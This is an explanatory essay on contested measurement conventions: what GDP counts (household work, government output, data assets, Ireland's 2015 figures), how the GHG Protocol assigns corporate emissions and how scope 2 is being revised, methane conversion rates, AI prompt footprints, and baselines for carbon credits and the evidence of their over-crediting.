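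The war had a large effect on the choice between them. According to *To GDP and beyond*, John Maynard Keynes's approach in Britain, which counted government spending, strongly influenced the Americans. Officials from the United States, Britain and Canada started negotiating a common method in 1944 and chose Keynes's. After the war, the body that distributed Marshall Plan aid in Europe used GNP as its benchmark. Officials had sound reasons to want a figure that helped them manage total spending, but a government more worried about living standards could reasonably have preferred Kuznets's approach.

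### What is a free service worth?

Government services such as free schools are also hard to count, because they have no sales. Kuznets treated taxes as the price the public pays for such services. In *Problems in Estimating National Income Arising from Production by Government* (1938), Means, Currie and Nathan proposed using costs instead. If a city spends $10 million to run a school, raising $8 million in taxes and borrowing the rest, the school's output is $8 million by the first method and $10 million by the second.

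Statisticians now value government output at cost. This is more sensible than a method that depends on how a city pays for its schools, since a school teaches the same lessons either way. But a good school and a bad one with equal budgets have the same measured output. Means and colleagues noticed a related difficulty during the Depression, when some public wages were really relief payments. They thought only the part that paid for useful work should count, which would have required somebody to judge how much of a relief worker's day was useful.

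### Childcare and imputed rent

Statisticians estimate what owner-occupied homes would rent for and add this "imputed rent" to GDP, as though the owners were their own tenants, but they do not add an estimated wage for the cooking that owners do at home.

The original reason for leaving out household work was practical. Kuznets thought it belonged in national income in principle, but Kane reports that the data were too poor. Rent was easier to measure, and Kuznets added it to his estimates in 1937, followed by the Commerce Department in 1947.

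The System of National Accounts 2008 gives fuller reasons for excluding household services. They have little effect on the rest of the economy, because the people who produce them also consume them. They have no market price, so valuing them is largely guesswork. Including them would also make the accounts less useful for studying inflation or unemployment. A parent at home would count as self-employed, and hardly anyone would be unemployed. The manual includes an estimated rent for owner-occupied homes to keep GDP comparable between countries and over time. Rates of home ownership vary, and without this estimate GDP would fall whenever tenants bought the homes they were renting.

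The difficulty of valuing household production is a practical reason to leave it out of GDP, but that reason has weakened. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has published separate estimates of household production for nearly 30 years. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, treats the household as a firm that sells services to itself, much as statisticians already treat homeowners as renting to themselves. The hours come from a national survey of how people use their time. Some steps are rough, such as splitting appliances evenly between cooking and housework, but hours matter most, and Bridgman considers those data high quality. By this method, household production was 16% of an extended GDP that includes it in 2024.

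The claim that household work is separate from the market is partly empirical, and the two neighbours are a counterexample. Families often move care between home and the market, and GDP changes when they do.

The argument that GDP is more useful without unpaid care is partly a value judgment. A central bank economist checking whether the economy is overheating is better off without an imputed wage for every parent, but an official planning support for elderly people needs to know how much care families already give. Both needs are genuine, and headline GDP meets only the first.

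The reason for including rent on owned homes is good, but it also applies to childcare, because the share of childcare that people pay for varies between countries and over time. A defender can answer that rented flats resemble owned ones closely enough to give a decent price, whereas a nanny's wage may be a poor guide to what a parent's care is worth. The two cases do differ in how well market prices fit, but only by degree.

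Statisticians could also change how the accounts describe care without imputing anything. Johnston, who worked for decades at the UN's statistical office, suggests reclassifying government support for childcare and home care as wages instead of welfare payments. Johnston says this would leave GDP unchanged, but that seems doubtful, since wages normally pay for output and statisticians would probably have to add the care itself to GDP.

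### The 2025 edition

The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition of the national accounting standard without a vote on 10 June 2025, in the resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). National statistical offices are due to implement it in 2029 or 2030. Two of its changes concern what counts as production and what counts as a cost.

One change treats data that an organisation collects for its own use as an asset, so spending on it counts as investment instead of a running expense. Suppose an insurer has value added of £600,000 and pays its own staff £50,000 of that to build a customer database. The new rules also count the database as output, which raises the insurer's value added to £650,000. The main argument for the change is consistency, since a database that a firm built for sale was already an asset.

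Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, gives the BEA's experimental estimates of investment in data. The method starts with the number of workers in each occupation, their pay, and the share of their work that goes into creating lasting data. The BEA sets this share using expert judgment and an analysis of job advertisements. It is 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators and 30% for accountants. Santiago Calderón then scales up the labour cost to cover other costs and assumes that a dataset lasts five years on average. On this basis, American organisations invested $875 billion in such data in 2024. Counting this investment raises the economy's growth from 2002 to 2024 to 2.21% a year, compared with 2.14% in the published figures.

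The difference is small, adding up to about 1.5% over 22 years. The effect on other figures can be larger, even though no firm does anything differently. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* reports that including the data raises the contribution of information technology to GDP growth by about a third. It also slightly lowers measured productivity growth, because some of what had looked like better use of resources now looks like more capital.

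The argument for treating data as an asset is that they bring lasting benefits to production. By that standard, a parent raising a future worker is also investing, but GDP still excludes unpaid childcare.

The other change is that using up natural resources now counts as a cost of production. An oil-producing country used to record its oil sales as income without subtracting the oil it had used up. The new edition subtracts this depletion when calculating net domestic product, which is GDP minus the capital used up in producing it. If GDP is 1,000, machines and buildings lose 100 of their value and the country uses up 60 of oil, net domestic product is 840 instead of 900. GDP is still 1,000. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) presents the change as a response to demand for measures that show whether current production is sustainable, so the stated reason is what people want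 to know.

Kuznets would probably have approved, because he thought gross totals were technical aids and the public should care about the net total. But news reports still lead with GDP, so a reader who sees only the headline will not learn that the oil is running out.

### Ireland in 2015

On 12 July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office told "a startled press conference" (Connolly 2017, *Global Production and Economic Globalization*) that the economy had grown by 26.3% in the previous year. This was because several multinational companies had moved intellectual property, such as patents, to Ireland, and some had moved their whole balance sheets, not because Irish people had become a quarter richer.

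Suppose an American company's Irish subsidiary owns the patents for a phone. It pays a factory in Asia $200 to make each one and sells it for $500. The phone never passes through Ireland, but the subsidiary owns it throughout, so the $300 difference counts toward Irish GDP. If the parent company had kept the patents, the $300 would have counted toward US GDP.

Under the SNA, value added from an asset goes to the country of its economic owner, the party that bears the risks and gets the rewards. The OECD defends crediting Ireland with the value added because control and decision-making appear to have moved there along with the legal title. It adds that hardly anyone would have objected if a company had moved physical equipment there. Any correction would also need invented prices and questionable assumptions, such as dividing a multinational's profits in proportion to its payroll in each country.

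Connolly, who worked at the Irish statistics office, puts more weight on timing. The 2008 edition began counting research and development as an asset just before international tax reforms encouraged companies to move patents to where they booked their profits, and Connolly doubts its drafters could have foreseen this. The OECD maintains that GDP would have jumped under the older rules too. That seems right, since Connolly explains that royalties from patents already counted as output before 2008.

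In 2017 Ireland's statistics office, on the advice of a review group, began publishing modified gross national income (GNI*). Gross national income is GDP plus what residents earn abroad minus what foreigners earn in the country. The modified version also subtracts the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the profits of companies that have moved little more than their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016 it was nearly a third lower than GDP. GDP correctly followed the SNA's rules on where production takes place, but Irish officials needed a different total to measure the income available to people in Ireland.

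### When the total sets a bill

Most of the European Union's budget comes from member states' payments proportional to their gross national income (GNI), which uses the same production boundary as GDP. Connolly describes how the EU's statistical office audits each country's figures because the payments depend on them.

In October 2014 the European Commission asked Britain for an extra €2.1 billion, due by 1 December, because revised estimates for earlier years had raised British national income relative to other countries'. France and Germany were due refunds. British ministers protested and got more time to pay, and Britain's budget rebate cut the net cost by about half.

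The boundary of what GDP counts can also change how much countries pay into a shared budget. Suppose two countries each have an income of 1,000 and share a budget of 20 in proportion to income, so each pays 10. If parents in the first country start paying each other for childcare worth 100, its income becomes 1,100. It then pays 10.48 and the other country pays 9.52, although the childcare payments give nobody more to spend.

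### Would a market-only GDP be neutral?

Defenders of GDP can reasonably say that it measures market activity and was never meant to measure welfare, as Kuznets told the Senate in 1934. They can add that comparing countries requires fixed rules. This is a strong reason to have a common manual, but it supports any shared boundary, including one that counts unpaid childcare. Comparability is also incomplete in practice. Connolly notes that in March 2016 only 62 countries had adopted the 2008 edition even in part, while 98 still used the 1993 edition.

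A common rule can also make different countries look comparable. According to *"National Income" in the Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press), Kuznets rejected a universal method because families in most of the world, unlike those in the West, still produced much of what they used. The SNA partly addresses this objection by counting food that farmers grow for themselves.

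Copeland (1937), in *Concepts of National Income*, defended the use of market prices despite their faults. He objected that national income treats whatever a "shyster lawyer" earns as a contribution of equal value. Prices also reflect monopolies and an unequal distribution of wealth. But he thought attempts to correct for such things would probably be arbitrary, so statisticians should presume against making them.

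Keyfitz (1993) proposed confining GDP to market activities and calling it "commercial GDP". The total would be easier to compile and free of value judgments, and the name would stop people from mistaking it for a measure of welfare. Keyfitz granted that a mother's cooking is worth more than zero, but argued that money totals can't measure welfare or the state of the environment.

The new name would help, and the change would remove disputed estimates such as imputed rent. But it would also remove the food farmers grow for themselves, and free schools would either need an exception or count as zero. Keyfitz concedes some "unavoidable departures from strictly market criteria" in his own note.

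A commercial GDP would fit the conditional defence well as a report of what people bought and sold. It would be less neutral as a basis for dividing the cost of the EU budget among countries, because someone would have to judge that countries should pay according to how much they sell. A country whose parents look after their own children would get a smaller bill than one whose parents pay each other for childcare.

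## Whose account should a tonne of carbon go into?

In GDP, each firm subtracts what it bought from other firms, so the grain in a loaf of bread counts once. Companies' greenhouse gas accounts have no such subtraction. Most large companies compile them under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a family of standards run since the late 1990s by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group. The standards were once voluntary, but a growing number of disclosure laws now rely on them.

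### One tonne in four accounts

The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers the generation of the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products. The main standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 and makes scope 3 optional.

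Suppose a gas-fired power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) while generating electricity for a bakery, and a supermarket sells the bread. The tonne is scope 1 for the power station, scope 2 for the bakery, and scope 3 for both the supermarket and the company that sold the gas. Together the four companies report four tonnes for the one tonne emitted.

The Protocol's designers intended this overlap. Quantis, a sustainability consultancy, points out that when a supplier cuts its emissions, the processor's and retailer's scope 3 totals both fall, which gives all three a reason to work on the same cut. If the tonne appeared only in the power station's account, a bakery that wasted electricity would look no worse than one that saved it. The drawback is that adding companies' totals together doesn't give a meaningful figure.

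Other rules would count each tonne only once. The business academics Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna have proposed that sellers pass emissions on to buyers along with the goods, much as they pass on the cost of materials, so that each tonne is in one account at a time. The power station's tonne would pass to the bakery, then to the supermarket, and finally to whoever bought the bread. This is tidier, but it rests on the judgment that emissions belong to the final buyer more than to the firm that burned the gas.

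### Territory or consumption

Countries have a similar choice. Under the UN climate convention, governments report territorial emissions, those released inside their borders. A consumption-based account subtracts the emissions from making exports and adds those from making imports. If a Chinese mill emits two tonnes making steel for a washing machine that someone buys in Leeds, the territorial method puts both tonnes in China's account and the consumption method puts them in the United Kingdom's. Unlike the companies' accounts, each method counts a tonne once, so in principle both give the same world total.

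The difference for a single country can be large. Official estimates for 2021 put the United Kingdom's territorial emissions at a little over 400 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into CO2) and the emissions caused by its residents' consumption at around 700 million.

Some of the disagreement over which method to use is empirical. Statisticians can work out most territorial emissions from fuel use, whereas consumption-based figures need a model of world trade and are less certain. Even with perfect data, though, people would still disagree about responsibility. A government can regulate factories on its own soil and has little power over those abroad, which is a good reason to hold it to the territorial figure. But a country judged only by its territory can improve its record by closing a steelworks and importing the steel.

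### Three figures for one data centre

Scope 2 has caused the most trouble. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the 2015 guidance requires companies to calculate it in two ways. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates, while the *market-based* method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

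If a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes.

Its owner also buys certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one for each MWh it generates, and can sell it separately from the electricity. If the owner buys 100,000 certificates, enough to match the year's total consumption, the market-based figure is zero. The wind or solar farm need not be nearby, or generating while the servers run. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* (2025) gives the example of a building in California that covers its night-time electricity use with daytime certificates from Texas.

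That document proposes two stricter rules for the market-based method. Certificates would have to come from the same hour as the consumption, and from a generator that could plausibly deliver power to the site. A company would calculate emissions from any unmatched electricity using the "residual mix", the emission rate of electricity that nobody has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate where no residual mix figure exists. If the data centre can match only 60% of its use hour by hour, and a fossil rate of 0.5 tonnes per MWh applies to the rest, it would report 20,000 tonnes.

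| Method | Calculation | Scope 2 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100,000 × 0.4 | 40,000 t |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 100,000 × 0 | 0 t |
| Market-based, matched hour by hour | (60,000 × 0) + (40,000 × 0.5) | 20,000 t |

The servers, the meter readings and the power stations are the same in every row. All three methods are transparent and even-handed.

The residual mix prevents an arithmetical error, the double counting of clean electricity. Suppose a grid produces 50 MWh from wind and 50 MWh from coal, and the coal emits 50 tonnes. One company buys certificates for all the wind and reports zero emissions. Its neighbour uses the other 50 MWh and applies the grid average of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, which gives 25 tonnes. Together they have used all the electricity but reported half the emissions, because both have counted the wind. Under the residual mix, which excludes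 the wind already claimed, the neighbour reports 50 tonnes and the total is correct. This seems a plain improvement, whatever one thinks scope 2 is for.

Real companies report figures close to the zero in the table. According to WattTime (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for a different method, Meta has matched all its electricity use with clean energy purchases since 2020, which has cut its market-based electricity emissions to nearly zero. NewClimate Institute (2026), a research group, estimates that about half of big technology companies' emissions come from data centre electricity and most of the rest from suppliers' manufacturing, mainly of semiconductors. It says these companies also commonly apply market-based accounting to their suppliers' emissions, although the Protocol calls for location-based figures there.

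### What the consultation found

The Protocol put the hourly rule out to consultation from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. It would have applied to large organisations, with smaller ones exempt. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) counts 1,072 responses, from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them. Of the respondents, 909 rated hourly matching on a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (full support):

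| Respondents | Number | Support (4–5) | Neutral (3) | No or low support (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 6% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| All | 909 | 22% | 7% | 70% |

These percentages describe the people who chose to reply, and many of them had money at stake. Companies would have to pay for hourly records, and software providers could expect to sell the tools for keeping them. But academics and non-profits split almost evenly, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

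Among opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. Exempting smaller organisations was much more popular, with 76% in favour. A few critics of the exemptions argued that a tonne from a small company is physically the same as one from a large company.

### Accurate about what?

Respondents disagreed about two things. The first was whether hourly matching would make the figures more accurate. Among supporters of the rule, 96% said it would better reflect how grids work, by ending claims to run on solar power at night. Among opponents, 71% doubted that it would make accounts meaningfully more accurate.

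Data can settle part of this. Grid operators know that no solar power was available at midnight. Respondents also cited Miller and colleagues (2022), who found that using annual average emission rates can overstate a user's emissions by up to about 33%, or understate them by up to about 22%, compared with hourly rates.

But accuracy depends on what the figure describes. Many respondents said that the market-based method records what a company buys and was never meant to trace the electricity it uses. On that reading, zero is accurate for the data centre, which did buy certificates for 100,000 MWh. If the figure is meant to describe electricity that could have reached the servers, zero is badly wrong and 20,000 tonnes is much closer. Other respondents thought the 20,000-tonne figure was no more physical than zero, since nobody can trace electricity through a connected grid at any level of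 detail.

Any statement about a company's "emissions from purchased electricity" is therefore a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense. The existing rule that companies report two figures partly implements the conditional defence, but a company that sets a target or advertises itself as "100% renewable" has to choose one of them.

### Measuring emissions or changing them

Respondents also disagreed about what the account is for. Some wanted scope 2 to be a neutral measure that assigns emissions to users, while others wanted it to push companies towards purchases that clean up the grid. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 14 July 2026, describes two "theories of change" among the replies.

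Under the "Three Pillars" theory, companies should get credit only for clean electricity that new projects generate on a connected grid in the same hour the companies use power, so that their money pays for clean power where and when people use electricity. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, rules should be loose enough for as many companies as possible to take part, because a larger market in certificates sends more money to renewable energy worldwide.

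Because both camps want emissions to fall, much of their disagreement is about whether strict rules redirect investment or drive buyers away. Supporters of hourly matching cited modelling from Princeton, TU Berlin and the International Energy Agency. *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, by researchers at the Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences, also concludes that the benefits outweigh the added complexity, especially on grids that already have a lot of wind and solar power. Opponents cited studies that project higher costs, and papers in which several non-profits warned of a shrinking market. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* goes further and argues that the new rules would have little if any effect on the climate.

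The proposal did not fully fit either theory. It required matching by hour and by place but did not require new projects, so research on all three pillars together gives it only partial support. It also made participation harder, as the other camp feared. The modelling does not show how many buyers would leave. Companies' warnings are some evidence, but companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

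Some companies want a third approach, called consequential or impact accounting, which estimates how much a purchase changes emissions across the whole system. In an invented example, buying 100,000 MWh from a new wind farm might avoid 80,000 tonnes of emissions on a grid where it replaces coal, but only 10,000 on a grid that already has plenty of wind. Certificates count the two purchases as equal. Impact accounting is attractive because it would steer money towards the coal-heavy grid.

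According to Kitco (2026), members of a coalition called the Emissions First Partnership favour this approach. NRDC, an American environmental group, argues in *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* that an "emissions offsetting approach" backed by some large companies is a loophole. Like offset credits, impact accounting needs a baseline. The Protocol has kept impact accounting outside scope 2 and is developing a separate statement for it.

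*Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* (McDonnell, 2025) reports that Amazon and Meta have lined up against Google. Google already tracks clean energy hour by hour (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*), so an hourly rule would presumably cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules* (Irish Times, 2024) reported that all three had funded and lobbied the Protocol. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but the spending suggests that the choice of rule is more than a technical matter.

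### Two metrics instead of one

At the July 2026 meeting, the Protocol's staff suggested satisfying both theories with two market-based metrics, each permitting different public claims. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported the idea in principle. The minutes list no formal decision, but according to the summary the Protocol published two weeks later, the board set the direction and asked the technical working group to fill in the details.

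One open detail is whether companies must report both metrics, either or neither. If both were optional, the owner of the data centre could publish the zero and leave out the 20,000.

Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* (2026) reported that the working group would reconvene in September and that a draft of a single standard covering all corporate emissions was due in the second quarter of 2027. Tim Mohin, who runs the Protocol, told Trellis it was unclear whether the public would see another draft of the scope 2 changes before then. The Protocol had once expected to publish a revised scope 2 standard in late 2027, but Terrascope, a carbon accounting firm, gives the end of 2028 as the target for the combined standard. Worland's *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About* (October 2026) still described who is responsible for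 each tonne as an open question.

Meanwhile, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). A company can then keep its annual claim, and readers can see how much of it depends on counting daytime solar power against electricity used at night.

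### How much CO2 is a tonne of methane worth?

All these accounts also depend on how they weight different gases. A company that leaks methane and burns diesel has to convert the methane into an equivalent amount of CO2 before it can report a single total. The usual conversion rate is the global warming potential, which is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen number of years, divided by the heat that a tonne of CO2 traps over the same period.

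The number of years over which warming is counted matters because methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, while some CO2 stays there for many centuries. The sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 2021, equates a tonne of fossil methane with 82.5 tonnes of CO2 over 20 years and 29.8 tonnes over 100.

Suppose an oil company can afford either to fix leaks that release 100 tonnes of methane a year or to replace equipment that emits 5,000 tonnes of CO2, but not both. Replacing the equipment comes first at the 100-year rate, which counts the methane as 2,980 tonnes of CO2, but fixing the leaks does at the 20-year rate, which counts it as 8,250.

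The IPCC's uncertainty range is about 19 to 41 for the 100-year rate and about 57 to 108 for the 20-year rate. The two projects in this example tie at a rate of 50, which is outside both ranges. The uncertainty in either rate therefore can't change the order of the projects, but the choice of period does.

In its fifth assessment, in 2013, the IPCC found no scientific argument for preferring 100 years to other periods, and called the choice "a value judgement" because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. Someone worried about heatwaves and crop failures in the 2040s has reason to prefer 20 years, while someone worried about the climate in 2120 has reason to look much further ahead. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules and the GHG Protocol both use 100 years, but New York State's 2019 climate law uses 20.

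A common period lets countries and companies compare their totals. The Protocol also asks companies to report each gas separately in tonnes, so a reader who prefers a 20-year period can recalculate the total. But an oil company that can fund only one project still has to choose a conversion rate.

### The footprint of a prompt

AI companies have started to publish accounts of their own. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, including a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. Google drew a fairly wide boundary compared with earlier estimates, counting cooling, ordinary processors and memory, and the idle machines it keeps ready for busy periods. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

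Google left out model training, data storage, the network that carries prompts to its data centres, and users' phones and laptops. The figure is also for a median text prompt, so it is of little use for judging long tasks or video generation.

The carbon figure is market-based, so it reflects Google's clean energy purchases. On the imaginary data centre's grid, at 0.4 grams per watt-hour, the location-based emissions from the same 0.24 watt-hours would be 0.096 grams. That is more than three times Google's total, even without counting the hardware.

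Including emissions from training would require another convention, for dividing them among all the model's uses. If training a model emitted 10,000 tonnes and people sent it 100 billion prompts, each prompt's share would be 0.1 grams. With a trillion prompts, it would be 0.01 grams. Nobody knows the total number of prompts until the company retires the model.

Leaving training out is reasonable if the figure is meant to help someone decide whether to send one more prompt, because the training has already happened. But a city council deciding whether to approve a new data centre for training models needs to know the training emissions that Google left out.

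## How can a saving be measured against something that never happened?

Companies also pay other people to emit less, and set the saving against their own emissions. What they buy is a carbon credit, which stands for one tonne of CO2 that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. A meter can record the tonne that leaves a power station, but no meter can record a tonne that stayed in a tree. The seller therefore compares what happened with a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project:

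credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

Leakage is the part of the saving that reappears somewhere else, for instance when loggers who can't get into one forest cut down another.

### One forest, two baselines

Suppose a 10,000-hectare tropical forest holds 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. Guards start to patrol it, and over the next year people clear 80 hectares, which releases 32,000 tonnes. If the developer assumes that people would have cleared 5% of the forest without the patrols, baseline emissions are 500 × 400 = 200,000 tonnes and, with no leakage, the project earns 168,000 credits. If the developer assumes 1%, baseline emissions are 100 × 400 = 40,000 tonnes and the project earns 8,000 credits.

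The baseline matters more here than how well the guards work. If they had held the loss to 40 hectares, the project would have earned another 16,000 credits, whereas raising the baseline by one percentage point would have earned it another 40,000.

Leakage also has to be estimated. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 forest projects, which on average deducted 2.6% for people who moved their clearing elsewhere and 4.4% for market effects, as when timber becomes scarcer and someone else cuts more. Estimates of leakage in the forest sector as a whole average 39.6% and range from −10% to 100%. Deducting the projects' combined 7% from the 168,000 credits leaves about 156,000, while deducting 39.6% leaves about 101,000.

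### Would it have happened anyway?

A saving is additional if it would not have happened without the payment for it. For a forest, the question is usually how much of the saving is additional. For a wind farm, often either all of the saving is additional or none of it is, because without the credits investors would either have built the farm anyway or not built it at all.

Many Indian wind farms sold credits through the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let rich countries meet their Kyoto Protocol targets partly by paying for emissions savings in poorer ones. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (2025), Calel, Colmer and colleagues looked for farms that didn't need the money. Their sample was 1,346 farms, 476 of them in the scheme, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

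The test compares expected profits. Suppose one investor builds a farm that should return 8% a year without credits, while another farm from the same period receives credits but should return 10% even without them. If 8% was enough to attract an investor, 10% presumably would have been too. By this test, at least 52% of the approved credits went to farms that investors would very likely have built anyway. Expected profit may not reflect some obstacles, such as a bank's refusal to lend, but those omissions would have to be large to account for half the credits. Regulated polluters bought these credits and used them to cover their own emissions, so Calel and colleagues conclude that the scheme substantially raised global emissions.

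Registries, the organisations that issue credits, can set baselines in two ways. With a *project-specific* baseline, each developer reports what would have happened at its own site, and the registry checks the report. A developer knows its site better than the registry does, so it can often exaggerate the saving. With a *standardised* baseline, the registry sets one figure for a whole group of similar projects, which removes that opportunity but creates another problem.

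Suppose there are two forests the size of the one above. Without guards, people would clear 3% of one and 1% of the other, but the registry gives both the average baseline of 2%. If both projects stop all clearing, each earns 80,000 credits. The true savings are 120,000 and 40,000 tonnes, so the total is right but the figure for each forest is wrong. If 80,000 credits don't cover the cost of guarding the more threatened forest, its owner will drop out, and the registry will have issued 80,000 credits for 40,000 tonnes.

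*Additionality of Carbon Offsets* models registries and developers as players in a game and finds that project-specific baselines may lead to fewer false credits but also to a smaller total cut in emissions. Which method someone prefers may therefore depend on whether they mainly want to avoid false credits or to reduce emissions.

### What happened in similar forests

Researchers have most closely studied forest projects that sell credits under the label REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. They judge the savings by comparing these forests with forests that had no project.

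One method, *synthetic control*, blends several unprotected sites into one comparison. Suppose the project forest loses 0.7% a year before the guards arrive, while site X loses 0.6% and site Y loses 1.0%. A blend of three parts X to one part Y also loses 0.7%. After the guards arrive, X loses 0.8% and Y loses 1.2%, so the blend loses 0.9%. If the project forest loses 0.8%, the guards have saved 0.1% of it, which is 10 hectares or 4,000 tonnes. Real studies also match sites on characteristics such as slope and existing forest cover.

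In *Science*, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 54 projects in 12 countries. According to the science magazine Eos, 32% of the 66 areas they studied lost significantly less forest than their controls, and 17% lost more. At 35% of projects, the baseline was ten times the researchers' own estimate.

When Tang and colleagues compared the projects' credits with the forest the projects had saved, they could verify only 13.2% of the credits. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that this is about double what earlier studies had found, partly because the new study covered more projects and more recent ones.

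Among those earlier studies, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) also used synthetic controls. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead combined six evaluations, including Tang and colleagues'. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) matched small plots inside projects with similar plots outside.

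| Study | Projects with claims to check | Share of the claimed saving likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | 18 | 6% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 54 | 13% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since two of the studies measured hectares and two measured credits, but every study found that projects had claimed several times as much as they had saved.

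Over-crediting is not limited to forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had earned almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimated that under 16% of the credits represented real emission cuts. The share was 11% for efficient cooking stoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas. Wind power and improved forest management showed no significant saving. The review found no suitable studies of credited projects in waste management or industrial manufacturing, so the average may not hold there.

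Swinfield and colleagues found that 36 of the 44 forest projects they studied slowed deforestation, though the effect was statistically significant for only 12. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* put the average cut in deforestation at 47% over five years. But deforestation in these forests was slow to begin with. Halving a loss of 0.4% a year in the 10,000-hectare forest would save 20 hectares, or 8,000 tonnes, far less than 168,000.

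Swinfield and colleagues also investigated why the projects' baselines were so high. Developers had based their forecasts on *reference areas* that were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left. One project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest services, while its reference area was 13.8 hours away. In the 17 projects with enough data, the choice of reference area accounted for about 57% of the excess, and the forecasting models for about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because the projects' own maps showed less clearing, which had the opposite effect. Two forecasting methods might give very different figures for the same forest, and developers could choose between them.

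### Are the researchers' controls any better?

A control group is a baseline too, and people who work in the carbon market have attacked the researchers' choices. Verra, the largest certifier of forest credits, called the work of West and colleagues "patently unreliable". Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the version in *Science* to be retracted or heavily revised in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Mitchard's affiliations include a private company, Space Intelligence, and one co-author sits on a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to check.

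Their best example is a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Three of its four control sites were in savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 km away. Unlike any of the control sites, the whole project lay in a logging concession. By Mitchard and colleagues' stricter tests, 24 of 30 project areas had controls that tracked them too poorly before the projects began. Dropping one filter from the method reversed the result for seven areas. These problems are strong reasons to distrust the figure for any single project.

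Mitchard and colleagues also found arithmetical errors. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the 89 million credits that developers expected, but the projects had issued only 65 million. Correcting this and a second error raises the share of credits that represent real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues concede is still far from 100%.

Their objection to the satellite map could matter much more. A map misses some real clearing and wrongly marks some standing forest as cleared. If it makes these mistakes at the same rates inside and outside the project, then:

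measured saving = true saving × (share of real clearing detected − share of standing forest wrongly marked)

In the wet tropics, the map's makers estimated these shares at 83% and 0.2%, so a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved about 83. In a study of drier African countries, the shares were 19% and 8%, so the same project would appear to have saved 11. Correcting the 9.8% with the wet-tropics rates raises it to about 12%, while the dry-country rates raise it to about 89%, in which case most of the over-crediting would disappear.

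Swinfield and colleagues tested this objection on a newer satellite map, which three of their six evaluations used. In 36 projects, that map showed a median of 0.26% of clearing a year, against 0.17% on the developers' own maps. So the objection fails for those three evaluations, which also found over-crediting. It may still apply to West and colleagues' figures for dry countries. Swinfield and colleagues could compare the maps only inside the projects, because project documents don't give the clearing rates in reference areas.

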